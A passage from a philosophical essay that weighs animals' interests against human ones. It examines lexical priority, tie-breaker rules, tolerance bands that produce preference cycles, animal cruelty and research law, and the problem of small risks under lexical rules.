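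Extreme speciesism gives every human interest lexical priority over every animal interest, so even the most peripheral human interest overrides an animal's most basic one. On this view, someone may kill a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter from its tail.

Interest-sensitive speciesism allows people to sacrifice an animal's basic interest for a human interest that is at least as basic, but not for a peripheral one. Under this view, if three men and a dog are in a lifeboat and all four will die unless one goes overboard, the men may sacrifice the dog, but people may not kill a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter.

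Sencerz objects that this principle ignores mental capacities. He imagines a driver who has to run over either an adult human or a kitten, and thinks she should obviously spare the adult. This case is a weak objection because interest-sensitive speciesism already permits her to. His comparison of a chimpanzee with a kitten is more effective. He thinks she should spare the chimpanzee, but a principle that distinguishes only between humans and animals can't explain why.

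VanDeVeer's own view, two-factor egalitarianism, considers both the kind of interest and the level of mental capacity. If one being lacks significant psychological capacities that another has, people may sacrifice an interest of the first for a similar interest of the second. If the gap is substantial, they may also sacrifice a basic interest of the first for a serious interest of the second. If the two have similar capacities, people may sacrifice a peripheral interest for a more basic one, regardless of which being has which interest.

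Sencerz applies this to a hospital whose construction would destroy an ant colony. The builders may go ahead, because the patients' basic and serious interests override the ants'. He thinks that if a pack of wolves lived on the site, the builders should move them rather than kill them, since wolves have much more sophisticated minds than ants and could live elsewhere.

The three principles differ most when a human interest is serious but not basic. Suppose a shepherd could survive without his flock but would struggle to find other work, and he can keep it only by killing a wolf:

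| Conflict | Extreme speciesism | Interest-sensitive speciesism | Two-factor egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's life or a dog's life | May sacrifice the dog | May sacrifice the dog | May sacrifice the dog |
| The shepherd's livelihood or the wolf's life | May kill the wolf | Unsettled | May kill the wolf if its capacities fall substantially short of his |
| A fly-swatter or a wildebeest's life | May kill the wildebeest | May not | May not |

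VanDeVeer's remaining two principles are at the extremes. One is a form of exclusion, and the other allows a more basic interest to override a less basic one, but never the reverse, regardless of species.

The last two columns of the table don't quite describe lexical rules. VanDeVeer states his principles as permissions, so a man who gave his place in the lifeboat to the dog would break none of them, but under a lexical ranking of outcomes, his choice would be a mistake. The principles also compare one interest with another and leave out numbers, whereas a lexical rule must hold for any number of animals.

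VanDeVeer thinks numbers matter. In a later paper, *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, he criticises a principle of the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan that would allow the sacrifice of a million pigs, or of every Siberian tiger, to avoid killing one normal human. VanDeVeer finds that conclusion incredible, and would presumably find it just as incredible if it came from his own principles. Anyone who uses those principles to define an upper tier is therefore going further than he did.

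A defender of human priority could limit it to life and bodily safety, as a German ethics commission did in a rule for driverless cars. The shepherd's livelihood would then lack lexical priority, and someone would have to weigh his loss against the wolf's.

People also have to decide which tier an interest belongs to. Sencerz reports that many of his students in Texas grew up hunting for food. They saw a clear difference between Inuit people who hunt seals because they have nothing else to eat and people who hunt for trophies, and most thought their own hunting was much closer to the Inuit's. Sencerz takes this as evidence that people understand the categories easily. Some of the students did need to hunt in order to eat. But the example also suggests a risk, because people who classify their own interests have a motive to call them serious or basic.

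### Dignity, numbers and equality

Immanuel Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but that persons have a dignity above all price. If he was right, it is a mistake to ask how many chickens a person is worth, because no number is equivalent. Defenders of this view usually base dignity on reason and autonomy. Kant and Thomas Aquinas both inferred that animals don't matter in their own right, but Sencerz argues that the inference fails. He thinks it more plausible that rational beings may use animals to support their existence as rational beings, which would allow killing animals to survive but not for pleasure or trophies. So an appeal to dignity supports a narrow upper tier of human interests better than a broad one.

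Another argument for lexical priority is that only giving animals' interests less weight leads to a conclusion many people can't accept. Suppose a person would lose 1,000 units of welfare by dying, and a chicken would lose 0.01 units from a brief itch. If a chicken has a status weight of 0.1, preventing the itch has a value of 0.001. Preventing the itches of just over a million chickens would therefore be better than saving the person's life. A lower weight only raises the number of chickens needed, while lexical priority rules out the trade completely.

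But someone can reject this trade without ranking humans above animals. Under Regan's principle, we compare the harm to each individual and ignore the total. The dying person has far more at stake than any one chicken, so she comes first. The same method can also favor a chicken over many people with small stakes. If a bird loses 50 units from factory farming and each diner gains 2, the bird comes first however many diners there are. Refusing to add up small benefits is therefore a reason to put grave interests before trivial ones, including when the grave interests are an animal's.

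The refusal may also be about killing. In one study in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, Kahane and Caviola asked people how many pigs would have to be saved to make it right to kill ten humans. About 84% said that no number would be enough. When the beneficiaries were other humans, 47% still said so. So a large part of the resistance to killing people for pigs is resistance to killing people for anyone. Someone could express that with a rule against killing, while still giving animal welfare substantial weight in other decisions.

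Some defenders are more concerned about equality among humans. Arneson (1999) describes the idea that some set of intellectual capacities entitles anyone who has it to "treatment as an equal member of the class of persons". Cleverer people would get no extra status, because status would depend only on having the capacities. Aliens who had them would count as equals too, and animals without them would have a lower status.

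This offers a clearer basis for equality than a scale on which every small mental difference counts, but it doesn't determine how far below persons animals should rank. Kagan's limited hierarchy also puts all ordinary adults on one level, but it allows enough harm to animals to outweigh a harm to a person. A defender needs a further argument to get from equality among persons to lexical priority, and the most obvious one appeals to dignity.

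### Different rules for people and animals

The American philosopher Robert Nozick considered, but didn't endorse, a different way to separate people from animals: "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people." On this view, people have rights that others may not violate even to produce a better result, while animals have only interests, which people should promote as far as they can.

Kahane and Caviola report that several leading philosophers have held similar views. Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote that animals have no claim against being killed, and thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Jeff McMahan divides the morality of killing into a morality of respect, which protects persons because they are rational and autonomous, and a morality of interests, which covers everyone else, including all or most animals.

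Nozick's formula applies different rules to animals than to humans, while lexical priority ranks animals' interests below human ones. The two views can therefore differ even in a case that involves no animals. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one, the lexical formula would require her to do it, since H would be higher. Nozick's formula would forbid it because the healthy patient has a right to life.

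They can also disagree when nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or a thousand pigs from a flood. If life is in the upper tier, a lexical rule requires her to save the person. Nozick's formula doesn't settle the choice unless people have a right to be rescued or someone specifies how much the pigs' interests count. Nobody has a right to a chicken dinner either, so a follower of the formula might well conclude that the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, a conclusion that extreme speciesism rules out.

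Kagan calls this kind of view restricted deontology. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and the restricted version applies this only to how we treat people. Kagan thinks most people find the restriction intuitive, at least when the choice is whether to kill one rabbit to save five others. He rejects it because many animals have some autonomy too, and he recommends that deontologists accept graded rights instead.

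Kahane and Caviola tested whether the restriction is intuitive. They asked 918 people to imagine infecting and killing ten healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred of the same species. Participants rated this from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. A quarter of those asked about pigs said it would never be right to kill the ten, however many pigs it saved.

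Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people accept weak constraints against harming animals and much stronger ones against harming humans. The average ratings for animals are on the "right" side of neutral, so many participants clearly thought that saving more animals could justify killing some. But if participants had followed Nozick's formula, their ratings should have been much closer to 7, since the vaccine saves ten times as many animals as it kills. Defenders of the formula therefore can't assume that common sense supports it, although, as Kahane and Caviola acknowledge, this doesn't show that the formula is false.

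### A whim against an animal's agony

Extreme speciesism allows someone to torture an animal for fun, as long as she enjoys it and no other human is worse off. Sencerz thinks this alone refutes the view, which seems to have no defenders among philosophers who think animals count in their own right. VanDeVeer described it but preferred another principle. *Science and Speciesism* lists Bernard Williams and Kagan among the few ethicists who defend some form of speciesism, but neither argues that human whims always come first. Kagan defends graded status, and Williams defends humans' loyalty to one another.

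Defending the broad version by denying that anyone really benefits from cruelty does little to protect the wildebeest. Torturing animals may worsen people's characters, and so their lives, but a buyer who never sees the animal may suffer no such harm, and she gets the fly-swatter she wanted. If the only objection concerns her character, the animal's agony counts for nothing in the decision.

Moving whims out of the upper tier is more promising. But even a narrow tier can give trivial benefits absolute priority if it includes every improvement in an important area of life. Suppose health is in the upper tier, and the chicken dinner would spare one guest a mild headache. Preventing the headache would then take priority over the lives of any number of birds.

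VanDeVeer's definition of basic interests avoids that result, because it covers prolonged, intense pain but not mild headaches. The upper tier then works as a floor. People's claims to reach it come before all animal interests, and above it, interests are compared by weight. This version is closer to Rawls's model, since a person can have enough food and be free of intense pain. But it still needs a sharp boundary. A pain just bad enough to count would take priority over any amount of animal suffering, while a slightly milder one would not. This causes trouble when harms change in small steps or are merely possible.

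A floor could also demand a great deal from people who help animals. As long as anyone is starving, money given to an animal shelter could buy them food instead. If the rule applies to every use of money, nobody should give to the shelter until everyone has reached the floor. A defender could avoid this by applying the rule only where a particular person's interest directly conflicts with an animal's, as in the lifeboat. She would then have to explain why a stranger's life comes first in a lifeboat but not when she is deciding where to donate.

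### The missing dividing line

Lexical priority draws an absolute line between humans and animals, so its critics ask what trait all humans have and all animals lack. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that rank humans higher usually appeal to rationality, autonomy and self-consciousness. Some humans with severe cognitive impairments lack these capacities, and many animals have them to some degree. Sencerz mentions that elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, that wolves make sure every member of the pack eats and that rats free other rats from confinement.

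The threshold that Arneson describes is one possible reply. As with the voting age, it matters only whether someone has reached it, not how far past it they are. But the threshold is difficult to set, because any threshold low enough to include every human also includes many animals.

Even a perfect threshold would not be enough by itself to justify lexical priority. A large difference in capacities might justify a large difference in weight, but lexical priority makes the difference in weight unlimited. The interests of someone just above the threshold would outweigh those of any number of beings just below it, even though their minds were almost the same. Defenders need to explain why crossing the threshold matters so much, as well as where it is.

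Other defenders appeal to relationships instead of capacities. Becker (1982) argues in *The Priority of Human Interests* that good people give priority to those who are socially closer to them, and that other humans are generally closer than animals. This argument covers humans with impairments, because they are members of families and communities. But closeness also comes in degrees, so the argument supports giving human interests extra weight better than it supports ranking them strictly first. It might even favour a person's own dog over a stranger on another continent.

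The psychologist Lewis Petrinovich based the boundaries on biology, listing children, kin, neighbours and species. Singer replied in The New York Review of Books in 2003 that if an argument justifies favouring both our own family and our own species, it should also justify favouring the group in between, our own race. If it can't justify that, he doubted that it could justify favouring our species. A defender could answer that families and human communities involve the relationships that matter, while race does not. But then the priority depends on relationships, and people have relationships with some animals and not with most humans.

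Another option is to drop species from the rule. Two-factor egalitarianism bases priority on psychological capacities, so an ape with a human mind would receive the same priority as a human. This avoids the charge of favouring our own species for its own sake. But the rule then no longer gives priority to all humans, and many people support lexical priority because they want to protect every human being.

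Sencerz defends two-factor egalitarianism as a rule for everyday use. He relies on the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished the simple rules people need in ordinary life from the careful reasoning they should use to choose those rules. Simple rules are useful because people have little time, make mistakes and favour themselves. One could defend lexical priority in the same way, because a rule against sacrificing people for animals is easier to follow than a calculation with uncertain weights.

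But for Hare, careful reasoning means seeking the best balance of benefits over harms. He thinks people should depart from an everyday rule when it is clear beyond reasonable doubt that they have conclusive reasons to do so. A great enough benefit to animals could be such a reason, so the priority would not be absolute. Hare's concern about bias is also a problem for this defence, because the people who apply a human-priority rule benefit from it.

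## Animal suffering as a tie-breaker

An exact tie-breaker counts animal suffering only when choosing between options that are equally good for people. It recommends the same choices as extreme speciesism, which ranks every human whim above any animal's agony. The objections to extreme speciesism therefore also apply to an exact tie-breaker, even though it sounds more humane.

### Why the two rules coincide

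Suppose someone has three options, scored first for human welfare and then for animal welfare: P (10, −5), Q (10, −2) and R (9, 0). A lexical ranking that puts every human interest first places P and Q above R, because 10 is more than 9, and Q above P, because −2 is more than −5. A tie-breaker also leads her to choose Q. She first discards R, because it isn't among the best options for humans, and then picks Q over P because it is better for animals.

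The same reasoning works for any list of options. An option with less than the highest H loses to any option with a higher H, so the top option in the lexical ranking must be one of those with the highest H. Among these, the ranking depends only on A. The tie-breaker chooses in the same way. It picks only a winner, but repeatedly removing the winner and reapplying the tie-breaker produces the full lexical ranking. Here that gives Q, then P, then R.

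Anyone who accepts the exact tie-breaker because it sounds kind must also accept that a person may kill a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter, if she wants one and no other human is worse off. They could avoid this by leaving whims out of H, but that narrows the upper tier.

### How rarely options tie

Suppose human benefit comes in n levels, and each of two dinners is equally likely to fall on any level, independently of the other. The probability that they tie is 1/n, so a cook who can distinguish ten levels will find a tie in one pair in ten, and a cook who can distinguish a thousand will find one in a thousand. If benefit varies continuously, the probability of an exact tie is zero.

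Real dinners differ in price, taste and preparation time. If the stew costs a penny more than the chicken and is otherwise just as good for everyone, the exact rule favors the chicken, however badly the bird lived. When a choice affects several people, a tie requires all their gains and losses to cancel out exactly. The exact rule is therefore close to exclusion in practice, since the two views differ only when there is a tie.

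How often ties occur also depends on how people measure benefits. A canteen manager who rates meals from one to five stars will find many more ties than one who uses a hundred-point scale. If both follow the exact rule, the manager with the cruder scale will do more for animals. Better information about what diners like would therefore lead to worse decisions for animals, even if nobody cared about animals any less.

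When people say they don't mind which option they get, a person or AI agent choosing for them could treat the options as tied. But "I don't mind" usually means that the difference is too small to bother about, and under an exact tie-breaker even the smallest difference takes priority over animal suffering.

### A tolerance band or a very small weight

There are two obvious ways to give animals more influence. The first is a tolerance band, which treats any difference in human welfare up to some size d as a tie. The second is to drop the tie-breaker and add animal welfare to human welfare at a very small weight w, which is a form of graded status.

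A small enough weight on A gives the same verdicts as the exact tie-breaker if differences in H have a minimum size and differences in A have a maximum. Suppose the smallest nonzero difference in H is 0.01 and the largest difference in A is 1,000. Any positive weight below 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00001, is then small enough, because even the largest possible gain for animals counts for less than the smallest human loss. The verdicts can differ once a choice affects enough animals to exceed that maximum.

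The two repairs can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a canteen could switch to a supplier that treats its hens better, and each hen would gain 50 units of welfare. With a weight of 0.001, each hen's gain counts as 0.05.

| Total human cost | Hens helped | Weight of 0.001 | Band of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Don't switch | Switch |
| 0.5 | 20 | Switch | Switch |
| 2 | 20 | Don't switch | Don't switch |
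| 2 | 100 | Switch | Don't switch |

With a weight, the hens' gains add up, so a large enough number of hens can justify any loss to humans. The band caps that loss at 1 unit per choice, however many hens would benefit. People who want to put humans first will probably prefer the cap.

Below the cap, however, the band can give animals more weight than equal consideration would, even though the scheme is meant to count them for less. It requires people to give up 0.9 units of welfare to spare a hen 0.01 units of discomfort. A utilitarian who gave hens equal consideration would reject that trade, because people would lose ninety times as much as the hen gained.

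The cap also depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose a caterer is planning ten dinners, and the diners would lose 0.5 units each time she chose the kinder menu. If she plans one dinner at a time, each loss falls within a band of 1, so she chooses the kinder menu every time and the diners lose 5 units in total. If she plans all ten together, the loss of 5 is outside the band and she must choose the crueller menu. Weighting animal suffering leads to the same choice either way, because the human losses and the animals' gains both grow tenfold.

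Large populations cause a similar problem. If a regulation made each of 60 million people lose 0.001 units, the total loss would be 60,000 units, far outside a band designed for a dinner party. Setting the band per person would allow the regulation, but it would also treat that total loss as a tie.

### How a band produces cycles

Suppose the canteen can choose between three egg suppliers, and the manager uses a band of 1 unit:

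| Supplier | Human welfare | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | −60 |
| Y | 99.2 | −40 |
| Z | 98.4 | −20 |

X is better than Y for humans by only 0.8, which counts as a tie, so Y wins because its hens suffer less. Y is also better than Z for humans by 0.8, so Z wins for the same reason. But X is better than Z for humans by 1.6, which is too much to count as a tie, so X wins and the rankings form a cycle.

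No supplier is best, because each one loses to another. A manager who compared her current supplier with one rival each year could go to the trouble of switching three times, from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X, and end up where she started.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky analysed this kind of rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. He gives the example of an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience. Because IQ scores aren't perfectly reliable, the employer chooses the applicant with the higher score only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Among three applicants, such an employer can prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

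Tversky thinks the rule is especially appealing when measurements are unreliable. Unreliability is also a good reason to want a tolerance band for human welfare, since nobody can measure the pleasure of a dinner to one decimal place. But an unreliable measurement is still some evidence. If the manager's best estimate is that X is better for people by 0.8, she ignores evidence by treating the two options as equally good for them.

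Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited the eight who showed signs of the pattern to five weekly sessions.

Six of the eight students made choices that formed cycles, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the two gambles were next to each other in the series, but chose the one with the better chance of winning 85% of the time when they were at opposite ends. Tversky later explained to the students what it means to have preferences without cycles, and they were almost certain that theirs had none. Someone who used a tolerance band for animals might likewise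 fail to notice that her choices formed a cycle.

*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have such cycles. That argument is about how people actually choose, so it does not affect the cycle among the egg suppliers, which follows from the arithmetic of the band whether or not anyone uses one.

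### Measuring from the best option

Tversky's rule compares options in pairs. Economists have since extended it to a general model of choice, as Manzini and Mariotti (2012) do in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*. A simple approach for the egg suppliers is to measure the band from the option that is best for humans. The manager rules out any supplier more than 1 unit below the best, then picks the remaining one with the highest animal welfare. X is best for humans, at 100, so she rules out Z, at 98.4, and chooses Y over X, which gives a single winner and no cycle.

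But suppose X goes out of business. The best remaining score for humans is now 99.2, and Z is only 0.8 below it, so Z is back within the band and wins because its hens suffer least. The manager's choice changes from Y to Z, even though the closure of a supplier she had already rejected shouldn't matter.

A defender could say that this is reasonable because the band limits how much people have to give up. Choosing Z means giving up 1.6 units while X is available, but only 0.8 once X has gone. But Y and Z have the same results for people and hens as before, so it is hard to see why Z should now be better. The rule is also easy to manipulate. A wholesaler who would rather sell Y than Z need only add X to the price list, even if nobody buys it.

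Rounding avoids both the cycle and the effect of removing X. If the manager rounds human welfare down to the nearest whole unit, the suppliers score 100, 99 and 98, so X wins. If X closes, Y wins. But the result depends on where the rounding intervals begin. If one interval ran from 99.1 to 100.1, X and Y would tie on human welfare and Y would win on the tie-breaker.

A fixed floor also avoids both problems. The manager could require at least 99 units for humans and choose among the suppliers that meet this standard by how well the hens fare. That amounts to a lexical rule with a limited upper tier, and it removes the cap on human losses. If two suppliers offered people 120 and 100 units, both would meet the standard, so the manager would choose the one that was better for the hens, even if people got 20 fewer units.

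Giving the hens' suffering a small weight produces a single score for each supplier that doesn't depend on the others, so it can't create a cycle. With each step from X towards Z, people lose 0.8 units and the hens are spared 20, so X wins if the weight is below 0.04 (0.8 ÷ 20) and Z wins if it is above. But anyone who chose a tie-breaker to limit what people might have to give up for animals loses that limit by switching to a weight.

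### What can be said for it

A tie-breaker is attractive mainly because people can agree on what to do in a tie without agreeing on how much animals count. If two options have the same H, the formula H + wA ranks them by A for every positive w. Someone who gives a hen a weight of 0.000001 therefore makes the same choice as someone who gives it a weight of 1.

Some people who think animals don't count in their own right also agree that cruelty to them is wrong. The philosopher Peter Carruthers bases morality on the rules that rational, self-interested people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and concludes that animals have no direct moral standing. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he still thinks it is wrong to torture a cat for fun, because someone indifferent to the cat's suffering may be callous towards people too. Kant gave much the same reason.

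However, Carruthers's reason applies better to a torturer than to a manager choosing between two otherwise equal egg suppliers, since few people become callous by picking the one whose hens suffer more. Defenders of equal consideration agree that animal suffering should break ties, but they think it should also count when there is no tie. Most views can therefore accept the tie-breaker as a minimum, but the claim that people owe animals nothing more needs a separate argument.

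Like lexical priority, an exact tie-breaker does not need the weight for chickens that Kagan leaves open. Someone using it may still have to compare animals with one another, for example if one option harms ten hens and the other harms a cow.

A tie-breaker forbids cruelty that benefits no human. But if somebody enjoys torturing a cat, the enjoyment raises H and there is no tie. With a band of 1, he may not torture the cat for 0.5 units of pleasure but may do so for 2, so the rule permits cruelty only to people who enjoy it enough. To forbid the torture in both cases, H must exclude pleasure in cruelty.

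### Laws against unnecessary suffering

Laws against cruelty usually forbid unnecessary suffering, which makes them look like tie-breakers. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence for someone to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if they knew, or should have known, that the animal was likely to suffer. Courts consider whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether they had a legitimate purpose such as protecting people or property, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose.

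Asking whether someone could have avoided the suffering is much like breaking a tie, since a farmer who could have achieved the same thing just as easily with less pain should have done so. The requirement of proportion goes further than a tie-breaker, because it can rule out a real human benefit that the farmer could get no other way. But the offence also falls short of a tie-breaker in one respect, because it doesn't cover killing an animal in an appropriate and humane manner. A healthy animal's interest in staying alive therefore doesn't count, even if nobody gains from its death.

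English judges required proportion long before the Act. In *Ford v. Wiley* (1889), the Queen's Bench Division heard the case of a Norfolk farmer who had the horns sawn off his cattle. An expert witness testified that the pain would probably last a fortnight or longer. The farmer said that the operation raised the price of his cattle by between 30 shillings and £2. Hornless cattle also took up less room. The court held that the magistrates should have convicted him, and Lord Chief Justice Coleridge wrote that there must be "proportion between the object and the means." Under an exact tie-breaker, the farmer's profit would have justified the operation.

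Judges can disagree about proportion, as philosophers do about weights. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Norfolk MP asked the government in 1891 to make the law on dehorning cattle uniform throughout the United Kingdom. He pointed out that five Irish judges and three Scottish ones had found the practice lawful, and that the English ruling against it had seriously affected farming in Norfolk.

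Gary Francione, a legal scholar at Rutgers University who wants to end the ownership of animals, thinks these laws protect animals much less than they seem to. Francione (2022), in *Animal welfare and society*, argues that they generally prohibit only gratuitous harm, meaning harm that serves no economic purpose. In his view, because animals are property, people take eating them for granted and ask only how much suffering it requires. Many places require slaughterhouses to stun large animals, for example, but he thinks this is mainly because conscious animals may injure workers and damage their own carcasses. If he is right, the law in practice is close to an exact tie-breaker, protecting animals mainly when protection costs their owners nothing.

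In support of this view, *Animals as Property* (Francione, 1996) quotes a passage from *Ford v. Wiley* in which Coleridge allows whatever fits an animal for its "ordinary use" to count as necessary. Coleridge did assume that people would keep cattle, and he accepted castration because he thought farmers couldn't keep bulls without it. But the court still ruled against the farmer, which shows that a judge can accept an industry and still refuse to let profit justify one of its practices. Francione has stronger evidence from the United States, where he reports that almost every state's cruelty law exempts virtually all established uses of animals, including food production, scientific experiments and hunting.

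His criticism also reveals a difficulty for tie-breakers, because their results depend on which options people compare. A cook who has already decided on chicken can use the rule to choose between two equally good birds by picking the one that had the better life, but it won't lead her to choose the stew if she never considers it.

Francione draws a far more demanding conclusion from the ban on unnecessary suffering. He argues that most people don't need animal products to be healthy, so the suffering involved in producing them serves only pleasure, amusement or convenience and is therefore unnecessary. This assumes that ordinary pleasures can't make suffering necessary. Under an exact tie-breaker, those pleasures count as human benefits and take priority over animal suffering, so someone can accept the tie-breaker and reject his conclusion.

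### The replacement rule for animal experiments

Laws on animal research come closer to a tie-breaker because they govern the choice between ways of obtaining the same result. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods, such as octopuses. Article 4 requires member states to ensure that, wherever possible, researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method that doesn't involve live animals. Article 13 prohibits an animal procedure if EU legislation recognises a method of obtaining the result without live animals.

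The rule still applies after a project begins. *Implementation of alternatives during the course of an authorised project* explains that if a replacement becomes available, researchers must stop using the animal method, even if they already have permission for it.

Suppose a recognised test on cultured cells gives a laboratory the result it needs but costs €500 more than a test on rabbits. An exact tie-breaker favours the rabbit test, because the extra cost makes someone worse off. Article 13 makes no exception for cost, so it forbids the rabbit test. It treats the two methods as tied once both can produce the required result. This works like a tolerance band, except that it ignores a whole kind of cost rather than costs below a certain size.

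When researchers do use animals, Article 13 requires them to prefer procedures that use the fewest animals, involve the animals least capable of suffering, cause the least pain, and are most likely to give satisfactory results. These aims can conflict, and the article doesn't rank them. If one procedure uses ten mice and another uses five but hurts each of them more, choosing between them means weighing the number of mice against the pain to each.

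The directive departs further from a tie-breaker when no alternative exists. Under Article 38, the authorities must assess whether the expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals, so they can reject an experiment even if it would benefit people. A tie-breaker never allows this if the benefit is larger than the band.

Some of the directive's limits are even stricter. Article 15 forbids procedures that cause severe pain that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved, and Article 8 forbids experiments on great apes. In 1996 Francione urged lawmakers to recognise animal interests that people may not trade away for any benefit, and these bans come close to doing that.

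But Article 55 allows exceptions to both bans. A member state may provisionally allow a severely painful procedure for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. It may also allow experiments on great apes to preserve a species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating disease in humans, if no other species or method would do. The European Commission must then either authorise the measure for a limited time or require the state to withdraw it.

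The replacement rule will protect more animals as alternatives improve. In the directive's preamble, the European Union describes the complete replacement of live animals in research and education as its final goal, and Article 47 requires the Commission and member states to help develop other methods. Each new method that works as well as an animal test lets researchers spare animals without sacrificing the result, even if nobody's view of moral status changes. The directive doesn't apply to ordinary farming, so the rule protects hens in laboratories but not on farms.

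## Tiny risks to humans and very large numbers of animals

The examples so far have mostly assumed that people know what each option will do. Usually they know only how likely the results are. Suppose a poultry disease has a tiny chance of infecting and killing a farm worker. Should the authorities kill a million healthy hens as a precaution if this lowers her risk of death by one in a billion?

Suppose that the worker would lose 1,000 units of welfare by dying and each hen would lose 5. The worker's expected benefit from the cull is the 1,000 units multiplied by the reduction in the probability of death, which comes to 0.000001 units, while the hens lose 5 million. With a status weight of 0.001, the hens' loss counts as 5,000 units. This is 5 billion times the worker's expected benefit, so graded status implies that the cull should not go ahead. The cull would be justified only if a hen's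 weight were below one five-trillionth.

A lexical rule is harder to apply. Its upper tier includes the worker's life, but it is unclear whether that tier also includes a one-in-a-billion risk of the worker's death.

### How much risk to tolerate

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) argues that a lexical rule can treat risk in only three ways, all of which fail. He mostly targets theories about people, such as the view that some rights are absolute, but the argument applies equally to ranking humans lexically above animals.

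If the authorities tolerate no risk at all, they must kill the hens, and they would have to kill a trillion of them for the same benefit. The lexical formula and the exact tie-breaker both have this result if H stands for expected human welfare, because 0.000001 units is still an increase.

Limiting the upper tier to human life doesn't help much, because almost every choice slightly changes somebody's chance of dying. If one egg supplier's lorry has to drive an extra mile, the added risk of a fatal accident takes priority over anything the supplier does to its hens, and over every human pleasure outside the upper tier. If catching a million birds for the cull gave somebody a two-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident, the rule would forbid the cull solely because of that risk.

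A defender could instead tolerate any risk short of certainty. The hens' lives could then outweigh a one-in-a-billion risk to the worker. But enough hens could also outweigh a 99.9% risk, because her life would have absolute priority only if her death were certain. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so the priority would hardly ever apply. People would need a weight for hens in nearly every real decision, and one attraction of a lexical rule was that it avoided this.

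The remaining possibility is to set a threshold for risks to a person's life, such as one in a million. No number of hens can outweigh a risk above the threshold, but enough hens can outweigh a risk below it. The hens in the example then survive, and the worker's life still has priority in serious cases. This view is probably the closest to common sense, but it gives the wrong results when people take many small risks.

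### How small risks add up

Suppose a government is considering 10,000 policies. Each would spare a large flock, but each would also create an independent risk of one in a million that somebody dies, which is just within the threshold. The chance that at least one of these risks leads to a death is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. That is roughly 10,000 times the threshold. The government may adopt any one of the policies if enough hens benefit, but it may not adopt all of them, however many hens benefit.

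This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not you do B, and acceptable to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. The principle does apply to the policies, because each one is equally risky whatever the government does about the others.

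The threshold can also require a series of acts that are each wrong by themselves. Suppose the government could carry out 10,000 culls, each lowering the worker's risk of death by 0.9 in a million. Each cull is wrong by itself if the flock is large enough. Together they would lower her risk by 0.9 percentage points, so the rule requires the whole programme.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published a similar argument in 2006. In their example, as Huemer reports it, a skier endangers several people's lives, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose killing the innocent is absolutely wrong, but someone may kill the skier to save the others if the risk that he is innocent is small enough. With two such skiers, each killing could fall within the permitted risk while the chance of killing at least one innocent person exceeded it.

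A defender might apply the threshold to the total risk from a series of choices. The government would then have a risk allowance. If it used this up by sparing hens in the spring, it would have to kill healthy hens in the autumn to avoid risks as small as those it ignored in the spring. It would also have to decide whether risks taken by other governments count. Huemer shows that the same approach would make criminal courts impossible. Even if juries convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk, millions of trials will take the total over the limit.

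Another proposal is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or by launching a missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shot but allows the missile, because each civilian in the cities faces a risk of only 10%. Similarly, a limit of one in a million would forbid exposing one worker to a two-in-a-million risk of death for the sake of any number of hens. Yet under the same limit, enough hens could justify giving each of 8 billion people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, which would kill about 800 people on average.

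A defender could also restrict the priority to intentional killing, so that nobody has to kill hens to prevent an accident. But a hunter who can't tell whether a shape in the undergrowth is a deer or a person still needs to know how small the chance of killing a person must be before she may shoot. Huemer raises the same difficulty for a rule against intentionally harming innocent people.

His own solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If the certainty of a death provides a reason of weight W against an action, a probability p of that death provides a reason of weight p × W. Small risks then add up without a sudden change in the verdict. Graded status already works this way, but anyone who adopts the solution must accept that enough animals can outweigh a human life.

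### Leaving out negligible risks

Chad Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that a lexical rule can survive these objections. Critics often represent such a rule by treating a death as infinitely bad, which makes any option with some risk of death infinitely bad too. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs that have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing her patient. On this representation all three choices are infinitely bad, so none is better than another.

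Lee-Stronach avoids this by calculating a separate expected value for each tier and comparing the upper tier first. The doctor must then choose the safest drug. By itself, however, this method still requires the authorities to kill the hens, because the cull lowers the expected number of human deaths.

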